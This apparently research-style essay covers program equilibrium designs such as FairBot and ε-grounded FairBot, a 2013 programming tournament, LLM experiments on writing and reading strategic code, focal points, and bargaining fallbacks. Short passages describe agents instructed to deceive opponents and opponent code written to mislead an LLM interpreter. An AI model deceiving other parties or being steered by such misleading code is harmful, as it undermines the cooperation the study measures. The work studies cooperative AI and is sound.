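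FairBot is still by far the most common choice in this equilibrium, so developers could still choose it by precedent. But a developer who is certain of meeting FairBot has a reason to submit something else. A pair of CliqueBots doesn't have this weakness, because CliqueBot defects against any other program. The pair remains an equilibrium as long as comparing the texts lowers the payoff by no more than 2.

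### How much the developers have to agree on

Developers who choose CliqueBot have to agree on the exact text. Those who choose FairBot, CIMCIC or ε-grounded FairBot only have to choose from the same family, and salience only has to pick out that family. Suppose each developer chooses one of these three, with equal probability, 80 percent of the time and otherwise submits DefectBot. They choose the same cooperative design with probability

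0.8 × 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.21,

but they cooperate with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If cooperation required the same design, the expected payoff would be about 1.43. Because the designs are compatible, it is about 2.28, ignoring the small effect of ε-grounded FairBot's coin.

A developer also no longer needs to think that a match is likely. With two incompatible designs, a developer should submit the one the other side is more likely than not to choose. If the other side chooses from the compatible family with probability f and otherwise submits DefectBot, FairBot earns 1 + 2f, which is more than DefectBot earns whenever f is above zero. DefectBot is better only if the other side is likely enough to submit something like CooperateBot.

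Many of the arbitrary choices that led models to incompatible conventions are also harmless within this family. Variable names and programming languages make no difference. Oesterheld's note restates an earlier result that two ε-grounded FairBots cooperate even if their values of ε differ, as long as neither value is above 2/3 and at least one is above zero.

A few choices still matter. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD, and whether PrudentBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot depends on a single number. PrudentBot does better than FairBot against careless opponents, but it requires more agreement about details, so it is riskier for a developer who can't confer with the other side.

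### Oesterheld's view

In the February 2026 interview, Oesterheld said that the proof-based and simulation-based approaches "are compatible with each other". The 2022 note calls its results reassuring because the programs cooperate despite differences in their overall approach as well as in their text.

Oesterheld was less confident about proofs in practice and asked, "what programs can one really prove things about?" Filan suggested that the proofs stand in for good beliefs that agents might hold about each other, and Oesterheld agreed. If so, compatibility in practice depends on whether something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs, and Filan was not sure that it does.

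Checking every possible proof in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length, but Critch and colleagues note that the order doesn't affect the result. If two FairBots both try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish almost at once. A published proof could therefore help FairBots cooperate quickly, though developers would have to adapt it to their own code.

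Newer simulation-based programs require even closer agreement. ε-grounded FairBot can't simulate two opponents at every step, because the simulations would multiply faster than the coin ends them. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so their simulations stop together. Oesterheld called the extra coordination "a price that one pays". If developers choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still stop, but the results about which payoffs they can reach no longer apply. The programs must also punish any program that uses a private source of random numbers, a rule that Filan thought would be hard to coordinate on.

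## Whether fame in the literature reaches the programs people and models write

FairBot, CIMCIC and ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another, so developers who can't confer will do well if each submits one of the three. But someone who has read about a design may not be able to build it, or may doubt that anyone else will submit it. Programming tournaments and experiments with language models give some evidence of what people and models write in this position.

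### The 2013 tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen organised a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong. Each entrant wrote a program in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. Each program played every other entry once but never played a copy of itself, and the highest total score won half a bitcoin. The designs were known in this group, and people discussing the tournament before the deadline referred to PrudentBot and to the paper by Barasz and colleagues, which was formally published the next year.

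According to Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), 21 programs entered, and the top three ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected 80 percent of the time. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28, which shows that luck mattered a great deal. A reader therefore ran the tournament another 100 times and got a different order.

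| Entry | What it did | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinn | cooperated with CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | simulated the opponent, with an extra test | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | defected 80 percent of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | simulated the opponent, with a trap for other simulators | 34 | 34.4 |
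| THE BLACK KNIGHT | cooperated half the time | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | cooperated half the time | 38 | 32.0 |
| nshepperd | simulated a variant of PrudentBot | 25 | 26.6 |
| HonoreDB | tested the opponent against a disguised DefectBot, then simulated it | 23 | 26.4 |
| Three CooperateBots | always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each |

Programs that play randomly no longer lead in the reruns, but cooperative programs don't lead either. In the official run, Quinn's program cooperated only with the three CooperateBots, and selbram's defected against every opponent.

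### How many entries used a known design

Mennen didn't sort the entries by design, but many entrants explained theirs afterwards. Besides the three CooperateBots, four programs moved at random. None of the entrants who explained their programs described a search for proofs, so nobody seems to have entered FairBot in its original form.

nshepperd's program came closest to a design from the paper. It began as a PrudentBot that required its opponent to cooperate if it did, and to defect against DefectBot. The first condition closely resembles CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues published nine years later. nshepperd then dropped the second condition, because exploiting CooperateBots also risks punishment from other programs. Three CooperateBots ended up entering.

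The program also had a bug that made it crash whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran other code, as the most interesting opponents did. Compatible designs don't help if the simulator can't run the other program, and this failure happened even though everyone wrote in the same language. A simulator written for Python would need a separate interpreter to run an opponent written in JavaScript.

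Simulation was more popular than proof. At least three entries (selbram's, BloodyShrimp's and HonoreDB's) contained what the entrants called a MimicBot, and a fourth was called "Mimic--". The version people discussed was ε-grounded FairBot with a small ε, such as 0.01. Oesterheld's article on it appeared in *Theory and Decision* six years later.

About a fifth of the entrants built on a design that no journal had yet published. They could have learned it from each other, since the rules allowed them to describe their programs and one of them posted a tutorial before the deadline. The precedent they followed came from a few weeks of forum discussion. The result also fits the suggestion that good designs are scarce, since there are few simple ways to simulate an opponent without getting stuck in an endless loop.

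### Why coin flips did well

MimicBot is weak against random programs because the coin flipped in its simulation is not the coin that decides the real move. The tournament used its own scoring, but the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 are enough to show the effect.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the opponent cooperates half the time. The simulation returns "cooperate" half the time, so MimicBot cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Since cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1, the expected payoffs are

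MimicBot: 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.45 = 1.95

coin flipper: 3 × 0.55 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.15.

The coin flipper comes out ahead in this match. But two MimicBots earn 3 each when they meet, whereas two coin flippers earn 2 each. If a share m of the opponents are MimicBots and the rest flip coins, the averages are

MimicBot: 3m + 1.95(1 − m) = 1.95 + 1.05m

coin flipper: 2.15m + 2(1 − m) = 2 + 0.15m,

and MimicBot is better as soon as m is above 1/18, or about 6 percent.

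The 2013 field had more simulators than that, so a shortage of them can't fully explain why they did badly. They were also no longer plain MimicBots. selbram added a test of whether the opponent reproduced its own code properly, intending to defect against programs that didn't really simulate, but the program defected against the other simulators too. "I expected a lot more MimicBot variants and mutual cooperations", selbram wrote afterwards. A developer who improves a famous design can lose the compatibility that made it worth choosing.

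### What the entrants expected of each other

BloodyShrimp also expected many MimicBots and tried to exploit them. A MimicBot has to give its opponent a copy of its own code, and a cautious author might leave part of the code out of that copy. BloodyShrimp's program checked whether the opponent's code changed in length and defected if it did. It defected against few of its intended targets, and mostly against programs that ran a simple test like the example in the rules. When everyone expects a default, people can exploit it, which gives them a reason to deviate that two strangers trying to meet at Grand Central don't have.

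One person who entered CooperateBot had read the same discussion but concluded that, with so many entrants trying to enforce mutual cooperation, their programs might all cooperate with CooperateBot but fail to cooperate with each other. Another person who entered it had copied the proposed strategies into a Python simulation, where CooperateBot did rather well. That entrant also didn't really know Scheme and found the more complex programs too hard to write in it.

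People used the discussion to predict what others would submit, and they guessed wrong in several ways. One commenter thought the serious entrants had planned for other serious entrants, while most people submitted something simple. BloodyShrimp largely agreed. Indian and American players made a similar mistake about each other in Jackson and Xing's experiment.

Announcements were no more reliable. Before the deadline, one participant claimed to have submitted a program that cooperated only with opponents that would cooperate with CooperateBot, but the submitted program defected against exactly those opponents.

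Some of this behaviour comes from the prize. In a program game a developer cares only about their own payoff, but in a tournament it also helps to lower a rival's. Quinn's nine-second wait made an opponent that simulated the program twice run out of time and score 0, instead of the 1 it would have got from mutual defection. Quinn still got 1, so the delay helped only in the ranking. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses how to reward entrants and includes Mennen's tournament among its examples. I would not read the 2013 results as a forecast of what developers with ordinary incentives would do.

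### Later tournaments and half-remembered designs

Entrants could use even less of the literature in a later contest on the prediction market Manifold, described in *which 240 character program wins*. They wrote a line of JavaScript that received the opponent's code and set a variable to 1 for cooperation or 0 for defection. A proof search doesn't fit in 240 characters. One entry counted the ones and zeros in the opponent's text.

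Filan, who took part, recalled that many programs searched the opponent's code for a string that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you", and cooperated if they found it. Filan recognised that any program can contain that string and defect anyway, but with so little space, crude checks of the text seemed better than nothing. An entrant in the 2013 tournament had tried something similar, asking that future programs include the word "LightninRoy" so that they and the entrant's program could recognise each other. Such a string is a deliberately created focal point. It depends on exact text, as CliqueBot does, but lacks CliqueBot's protection against cheats.

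Designs can also change as people pass them on. JustBot, another program from the paper by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with opponents that cooperate with FairBot. In the 2013 discussion, one participant thought JustBot tested opponents against CooperateBot, and another corrected them. The same confusion came up in the comments on *Is there only one FairBot?*, where one person posted code for JustBot and another mistook the correct version for a typo, because the name seemed to imply a test against CooperateBot.

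The difference matters when JustBot meets PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. The real JustBot therefore cooperates with PrudentBot and the misremembered one defects, though both developers would sincerely say they had submitted JustBot.

Well-known designs do reach people who look for them. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* opens by naming simulation and proof as the two standard approaches, with a paper for each. Its author chooses simulation because it is easier to program, saying that proving what an arbitrary program does "is certainly out of my skill set", and starts from a short Python version of ε-grounded FairBot. Oesterheld also points to a Scheme version that includes the code the program needs to reproduce itself, so a newcomer could now copy what the 2013 entrants had to work out.

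### Whether models can read a strategy without its name

Models are less likely to be stopped by an unfamiliar programming language. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models understand strategic code, using 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

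Many of these strategies are well known, so a model might recognise a strategy's name and ignore its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore made two altered versions of the code. In the masked version, they removed the comments and replaced the strategy names. In the obfuscated version, they replaced every name in the code, including variable and function names, with meaningless strings. The table gives the accuracy of five of the twelve models. They told all but o4-mini, which reasons by default, to think step by step.

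| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |

For the ten models told to think step by step, masking lowered scores by about a third of a percentage point on average, and obfuscation by about six points. The models relied mostly on the programs' logic, so a model could understand a developer's design even if it had never been published.

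The question was easy, though, because predicting how a program treats an unconditional cooperator doesn't require reasoning about two programs that read each other, which is where most of Critch's computer scientists went wrong on FairBot. Models were also significantly less accurate on programs that use randomness, as ε-grounded FairBot does. And understanding a strategy one is shown is different from thinking of it when asked to write a program.

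### What one model wrote over ten rounds

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs. Every agent used Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In each of ten programming rounds, two agents each submitted a Python program. The two programs could read each other's code and then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before writing its next version, each agent saw the opponent's previous program and the history of play. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

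The researchers measured code reading by tracing the opponent's source code through each program's variables, function calls and conditions. The code-reading score was highest in the first round of programming and then dropped sharply. The agents still reacted to each other. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified only 9.9 percent of the later programs' strategic responses as developed independently of the opponent's previous program. But the agents now adapted between rounds, while the programs themselves relied on the history of moves. The programs also became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat.

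In each round of this experiment, both programs score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Two tit-for-tat programs therefore score 30 each over ten rounds. A program that always defects against tit for tat scores 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14. The best a defector can do against tit for tat is cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which scores 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Reading the opponent's code could help a program catch that final defection, but the defector gains only two points over cooperating throughout.

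None of this carries over to a single round. Tit for tat cooperates first and retaliates only in later rounds, so in a one-shot game it is equivalent to CooperateBot, and it scores 0 against DefectBot while DefectBot scores 4. A model that submitted tit for tat unchanged would be submitting one of the worst programs available. It would have to notice that its program must now respond to the opponent's code instead of the opponent's past moves. Making that substitution well produces ε-grounded FairBot, which gives some reason to hope that a model very familiar with tit for tat would find it, but the experiment didn't test this.

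The first round of programming is the better guide to the one-shot case because the agents, like developers who can't confer, had not yet seen any opponent's program. Their programs also read the most code in that round. The score measures how much a program uses the opponent's text but gives little indication of how, since both a search for the word "defect" and a full simulation use the text.

Agreement between Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents is also weak evidence of agreement between developers, because Kimi K2 played every side. When Hayler and colleagues had five models write programs for Cat and Dog, some models matched perfectly with their own programs but failed with every other model's. Those programs came from different companies but, unlike Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's, could not read each other.

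The instructions mattered too. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to project how a population of the three kinds of agent would evolve if successful kinds became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. Which kind takes over depends on the starting mix.

### Models as interpreters

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose using language models as approximate interpreters of code. No general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, and comparing texts is brittle, but a model can often identify what a program is for. Their method gives a model the opponent's source code and has it write a program in response. The model then revises the program using written feedback based on the score and on tests of whether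 the code runs. They report that this solves several standard coordination games and a task in which agents forage together on a grid. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with the basic idea.

For developers who cannot confer, the revision process is of no use, since they never see the other program before they submit their own. An interpreter inside the submitted program would be. Imagine a FairBot that asks a model whether the opponent is going to cooperate, instead of searching for a proof. Suppose the model is wrong 12 percent of the time, roughly o4-mini's error rate on the easier question above, and that errors on the two sides are independent. Two such programs would each cooperate with probability 0.88 and earn

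3 × 0.88 + 1 × 0.12 = 2.76.

DefectBot would fool the program 12 percent of the time and earn 1 + 3 × 0.12 = 1.36. Mistakes of this size lower payoffs, but not nearly enough to undermine cooperation, and neither developer needs to know the other's design. However, errors may be correlated or deliberately induced. An opponent's author can write code to mislead the interpreter, and some of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents had instructions to do this through their code's presentation or logic.

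### From training text to a default

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that writing about strategy in the training data may have shaped the programs. They say tit for tat is heavily represented in that data, and they included a second game, the Coin Game, partly because it has no such standard solution. In it, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for taking a coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The agents' programs for this game grew more complex over most of the experiment. One deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated the opponent's reply to each of its possible moves and chose the move with the best result.

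Kimi K2 settled on tit for tat in the game that has a famous strategy, but kept producing new strategies in the Coin Game, which has none. Training text may have supplied the default, or tit for tat may simply be a good answer to an easy game while the Coin Game is hard. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the model had the same training in both cases.

Changing the training text can test whether a design is popular because it was published or because the problem leads to it. Fortier and colleagues changed the training text to study metaphors. A similar experiment for program games would train one copy of a model on documents about ε-grounded FairBot, leave another copy unchanged, and ask both for a program that does well in a single round. If both wrote ε-grounded FairBot equally often, the problem would explain the design's popularity. If only the copy trained on those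 documents wrote it, publication would matter, and the number of documents needed would indicate how much influence a few papers can have when people have written so much more about tit for tat.

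## Whether a default survives when developers want different outcomes

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case for a published default, because a design that gets both players a payoff of 3 suits both developers. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that most research on cooperation between learning agents uses games of this kind. They are more worried about bargaining problems, where the players disagree about which of several efficient outcomes is best. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

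A small example is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but like different composers.

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

### A template that leaves the outcome open

Tennenholtz's folk theorem doesn't help the players choose, because it allows any achievable payoffs that give each player at least the minimum they can secure against punishment. Here that minimum is 1.2. If Player 2 chooses Bach 40 percent of the time, Player 1 has an expected payoff of 1.2 whichever composer they choose, and no other mix would hold Player 1 to less. The payoffs 3, 2 and 2, 3 are both above this minimum, so the theorem allows both.

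Oesterheld's design for games in general is ε-grounded πBot, where π stands for a policy that the developer fills in:

```
ε-grounded πBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: play π's opening move
    otherwise: run opponent(me) and play π's reply to its move
```

ε-grounded FairBot is the version that opens with cooperation and replies by copying. Copying is also a sensible reply in Bach or Stravinsky, but nothing in the template determines which composer to open with.

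Suppose each developer opens with their own favourite and sets ε to 0.1. Let b₁ and b₂ be the probabilities that the two programs choose Bach. Then

b₁ = 0.1 + 0.9b₂ and b₂ = 0.9b₁,

which gives b₁ = 0.53 and b₂ = 0.47. The programs flip separate coins, so they match only about half the time, and each player expects 1.25. If both had opened with Bach, they would have matched every time. Different values of ε did no harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but different opening moves cost both players dearly here.

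Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for their version with shared random numbers, showing that programs can reach any payoffs strictly above the minimum. This gives developers more outcomes to choose from but doesn't help them choose. Two copiers with opposite opening moves even do worse with shared random numbers. If they use the same ε, they swap composers at every step and never match.

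### When both developers insist

A developer might also submit a program that always chooses Bach. If the other developer submits one that always chooses Stravinsky, both get 0, although either could have had 2 by giving way.

Access to source code can encourage this, as *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows with a similar game about scheduling a meeting. In the concert game, suppose Player 1 expects Player 2's program to choose Stravinsky against every program except one whose text is exactly "always Bach". Such a program would be reasonable for Player 2, since it accepts Bach against a stubborn opponent and tries for the better outcome against everyone else. But Player 1's best reply is to submit "always Bach" and get 3. If Player 2 has the mirror-image expectation and submits "always Stravinsky", both get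 0, because each developer chose the best program for a mistaken belief about the other's.

A precedent could still determine which outcome developers choose. Suppose Bach is the published default, and a developer thinks the other side will follow it with probability p. Player 2 expects to earn 2p by following it and 3(1 − p) by choosing Stravinsky, so following is better only if p is above 0.6. Player 1, who prefers Bach, does better by following if p is above 0.4. With equal payoffs, both thresholds would be 0.5.

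A slight conflict of interest barely changes these thresholds. If the favourite outcome pays 5.10 and the other pays 5, the disadvantaged player needs p to be above 50.5 percent. People react to such a conflict much more strongly than this small change would suggest.

### How ten cents can spoil a focal point

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested whether people still coordinate on a famous building when each player earns more at a different one. Participants imagined being paired with a University of Chicago student, with both choosing between the famous Sears Tower and the obscure AT&T Building across the street. When a match on either building paid both players 100 dollars, 90 percent chose the Sears Tower, so two random players would match 82 percent of the time. When a match paid one player a dollar more at one building and the other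 player a dollar more at the other, the expected matching rate fell to 52 percent. With a difference of ten dollars it was 50 percent, the same as if both players had tossed coins.

Those payoffs were imaginary, but a classroom game with real money gave similar results. Players chose X or Y and earned nothing unless they matched. The instructions in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points Is Limited"* told players that matching was in both players' interest. In the unequal versions, Player 1 earned more from a match on Y and Player 2 from a match on X.

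| Payoffs for a match | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Expected matching rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Most players chose the option their partner preferred when the difference was ten cents, but chose their own favourite when it was larger. Both patterns are bad for matching, because two players fail to match if each chooses the other's favourite or each chooses their own.

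Crawford and colleagues explain the reversal with a model in which many players assume that others are slightly more likely to choose their own favourite. Suppose Player 1 expects Player 2 to choose X 52 percent of the time. When the difference is ten cents, X earns Player 1 an average of 5 × 0.52 = 2.60 and Y earns 5.10 × 0.48 = 2.45, so Player 1 chooses X. When Y pays 6, it earns an average of 2.88, so Player 1 chooses Y. A smaller group expects the partner to reason this way and does the opposite.

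In *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, larger payoffs led more people to choose the salient label when both players earned the same, but had no such effect when the payoffs were unequal. In the unequal games, matching rates stayed close to what players would achieve by randomising in equilibrium. Even a small advantage for one developer may therefore be enough to make people stop relying on a default.

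### Dividing discs with a language model

Language models did better in the Bargaining Table, a game that Aharon and colleagues adapted from an experiment with 93 students. Two players each have a square on a 9 × 9 board with several discs on it. For each disc, the players separately choose who should get it. If they choose the same player, that player earns the disc's value. If they disagree, both lose 20 percent of it.

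Players have an incentive to claim too much under these rules. Suppose a disc is worth v and the other player will let you have it with probability y. Claiming the disc earns vy − 0.2v(1 − y) on average, and giving it up earns −0.2vy. Claiming is better whenever y is above 1/7, but if both players claim the disc, both lose.

The positions of the discs can help. On one of the boards, if every disc goes to the nearer player, each player gets discs worth 6. A player who claims everything while the other follows this rule gets 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 4.8. So the obvious rule on this board also produces an equal split, while choosing either composer does not.

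Aharon and colleagues paired two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, with the students' recorded choices. The table shows the average payoffs under three of the instructions they tried.

| Extra instruction to the model | 20b: model | 20b: student | 120b: model | 120b: student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.5 | 18.8 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| Maximise your own payoff | 25.3 | 15.0 | 27.3 | 31.5 |
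| Maximise the total payoff | 29.9 | 18.1 | 29.1 | 32.9 |

Both models earned less when told to maximise their own payoff than when told to maximise the total. The larger model behaved much like a program that always gives discs to the nearer player, and its partners did far better than the smaller model's partners. More reasoning effort didn't raise payoffs. These results are encouraging for developers whose models play such games, although two models that both tend to concede could also clash, as the students with ten cents at stake did.

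### Different ideas of fairness

Two developers who both want a fair outcome can still fail to match. Stastny and colleagues distinguish two cases. The first is a symmetric game such as Bach or Stravinsky, where swapping the players turns payoffs of 3, 2 into 2, 3. Choosing between these outcomes with a fair coin that both players can see gives each player 2.5 on average, and it is the fair choice under every standard that treats the players alike. Crawford's games were also symmetric, but the players had no shared coin.

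Programs could use Cooper's shared random numbers as a coin flip. Their developers would still have to agree that, say, a number below one half means Bach. This choice is as arbitrary as what a light bulb means in Cat and Dog, but neither developer would mind which meaning they used.

If Bach gives the two players payoffs of 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 and 2, a coin flip is no longer enough to settle which outcome to choose. Three common standards of fairness then lead to three different choices.

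| Standard | Bach (4, 1) | Stravinsky (2, 2) | Fair coin (3, 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest total | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Best for the worse-off player | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Highest product | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

If one developer maximises the total payoff and the other prioritises the worse-off player, their programs choose different composers and both get 0, even though neither developer was trying to exploit the other. Fairness rules out some outcomes but often leaves several reasonable ones. For example, no impartial standard favours payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10).

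Stastny and colleagues trained agents on repeated games of this kind. Algorithms that cooperate well in social dilemmas failed when such disagreement was possible. Agents that could switch between several standards, and so find one they shared, cooperated significantly more.

A developer who accepts more standards clashes with fewer opponents but is easier to exploit. For example, if Player 2 accepts either the total or the worse-off standard and Player 1 accepts only the total, they choose Bach, and Player 1 gets 4 by being inflexible. Stastny and colleagues conclude that switching between standards cannot remove this trade-off.

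### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which developers can keep their demands and add a fallback. They build on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to both players' programs that never leave either player worse off than under the original programs. For example, two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery for it, with each party's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war.

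In the simplest version, each program names one replacement for every inefficient outcome, and the replacement takes effect only if both name the same one. But then the developers must agree on the replacement, which is the original problem again. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a whole set of replacements. In Bach or Stravinsky it works like this:

1. Each program checks whether the other also follows the renegotiation template. If not, it plays its default, which here is "always Bach" for Player 1 and "always Stravinsky" for Player 2.
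2. If both follow the template, each program works out what the two defaults would do against each other. They would mismatch and earn 0 each.
3. Each program has a set of outcomes it would accept instead. The set can depend on the other program.
4. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome in the overlap that no other outcome there improves on, and both programs play their part in it. Otherwise they play their defaults.

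If Player 1 accepts only the payoffs (3, 2) and Player 2 accepts only (2, 3), their sets of acceptable outcomes don't overlap. Every efficient outcome gives each player at least 2, so Player 1 can also accept every outcome that gives Player 2 exactly 2 and Player 1 between 2 and 3. Player 2 can do the same with the roles reversed. The sets now overlap at (2, 2), and each player gets 2 instead of 0. The programs can produce these payoffs with a joint lottery that chooses Bach for both players 40 percent of the time, Stravinsky for both 40 percent, and a mismatch 20 percent.

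The deliberate mismatch makes the offer safe. Player 1 has offered Player 2 no more than the worst efficient outcome would give, so Player 2 has no new reason to hold out against 3, 2. Player 1 also makes the offer only to programs with which the result would otherwise be worse. If Player 1 made the offer to every program, the selection rule might choose one of the added outcomes over one that Player 1 preferred.

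Each player thus gets at least the worst payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, without having to agree on a particular improvement. In the game with 4, 1 and 2, 2, this guarantees 2 for Player 1 and 1 for Player 2, so developers with different ideas of fairness no longer end up with nothing. The guarantee doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so renegotiation can't replace FairBot there. The outcome 4, 0 is efficient because Player 1 can't do better, so the worst efficient payoff is 0, which is less than the 1 each player gets from mutual defection.

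### What the developers must believe

The guarantee holds even if developers are wrong about which program the other will submit, but it requires each to be certain of two things. The first is that a program that never renegotiates will treat a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat that program's default. The second is that the other side won't respond to the extra offers by withdrawing its own. The selection rule must also never leave a player worse off when the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both. Finally, developers must include the extra offers even when doing so makes no difference to their expected payoff.

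DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate, but a program could do so by accident. The program that gives way only to the exact text "always Bach" shares CliqueBot's weakness and would not recognise "always Bach" inside a renegotiation template. It would choose Stravinsky, and Player 1 would get 0 instead of 3.

The developers also need a template that both programs can recognise and a shared selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that developers have no reason to fight over the rule, because any result possible under one rule is possible under another if the developers adjust the sets they accept. They compare choosing a rule to agreeing on a programming language. A published precedent could help developers settle on a rule, because those who disagree about Bach and Stravinsky may not care which rule they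 use.

### Why the guarantee can't be higher

A guarantee of 2 is less than the 2.5 both players could get on average from a fair coin. But offering 2.5 to Player 2 is no longer safe, because a Player 2 who would otherwise have accepted 3, 2 now has a reason to refuse it and wait for the better offer.

More rounds of renegotiation don't remove the problem, even if every round must make both players better off. Suppose Player 1 believes Player 2 will most likely end up accepting 2.99 for Player 1 and 2.01 for Player 2, and will otherwise accept even 3 for Player 1 and 2 for Player 2. Player 1 should then make tiny concessions that never let Player 2 have more than 2.01. If Player 2 believes the same about Player 1, both make tiny concessions and finish with about 2.01 each. These beliefs satisfy all the assumptions behind the guarantee. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in such bargaining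 problems, beliefs like these can keep both players arbitrarily close to the guaranteed minimum for any fixed number of rounds.
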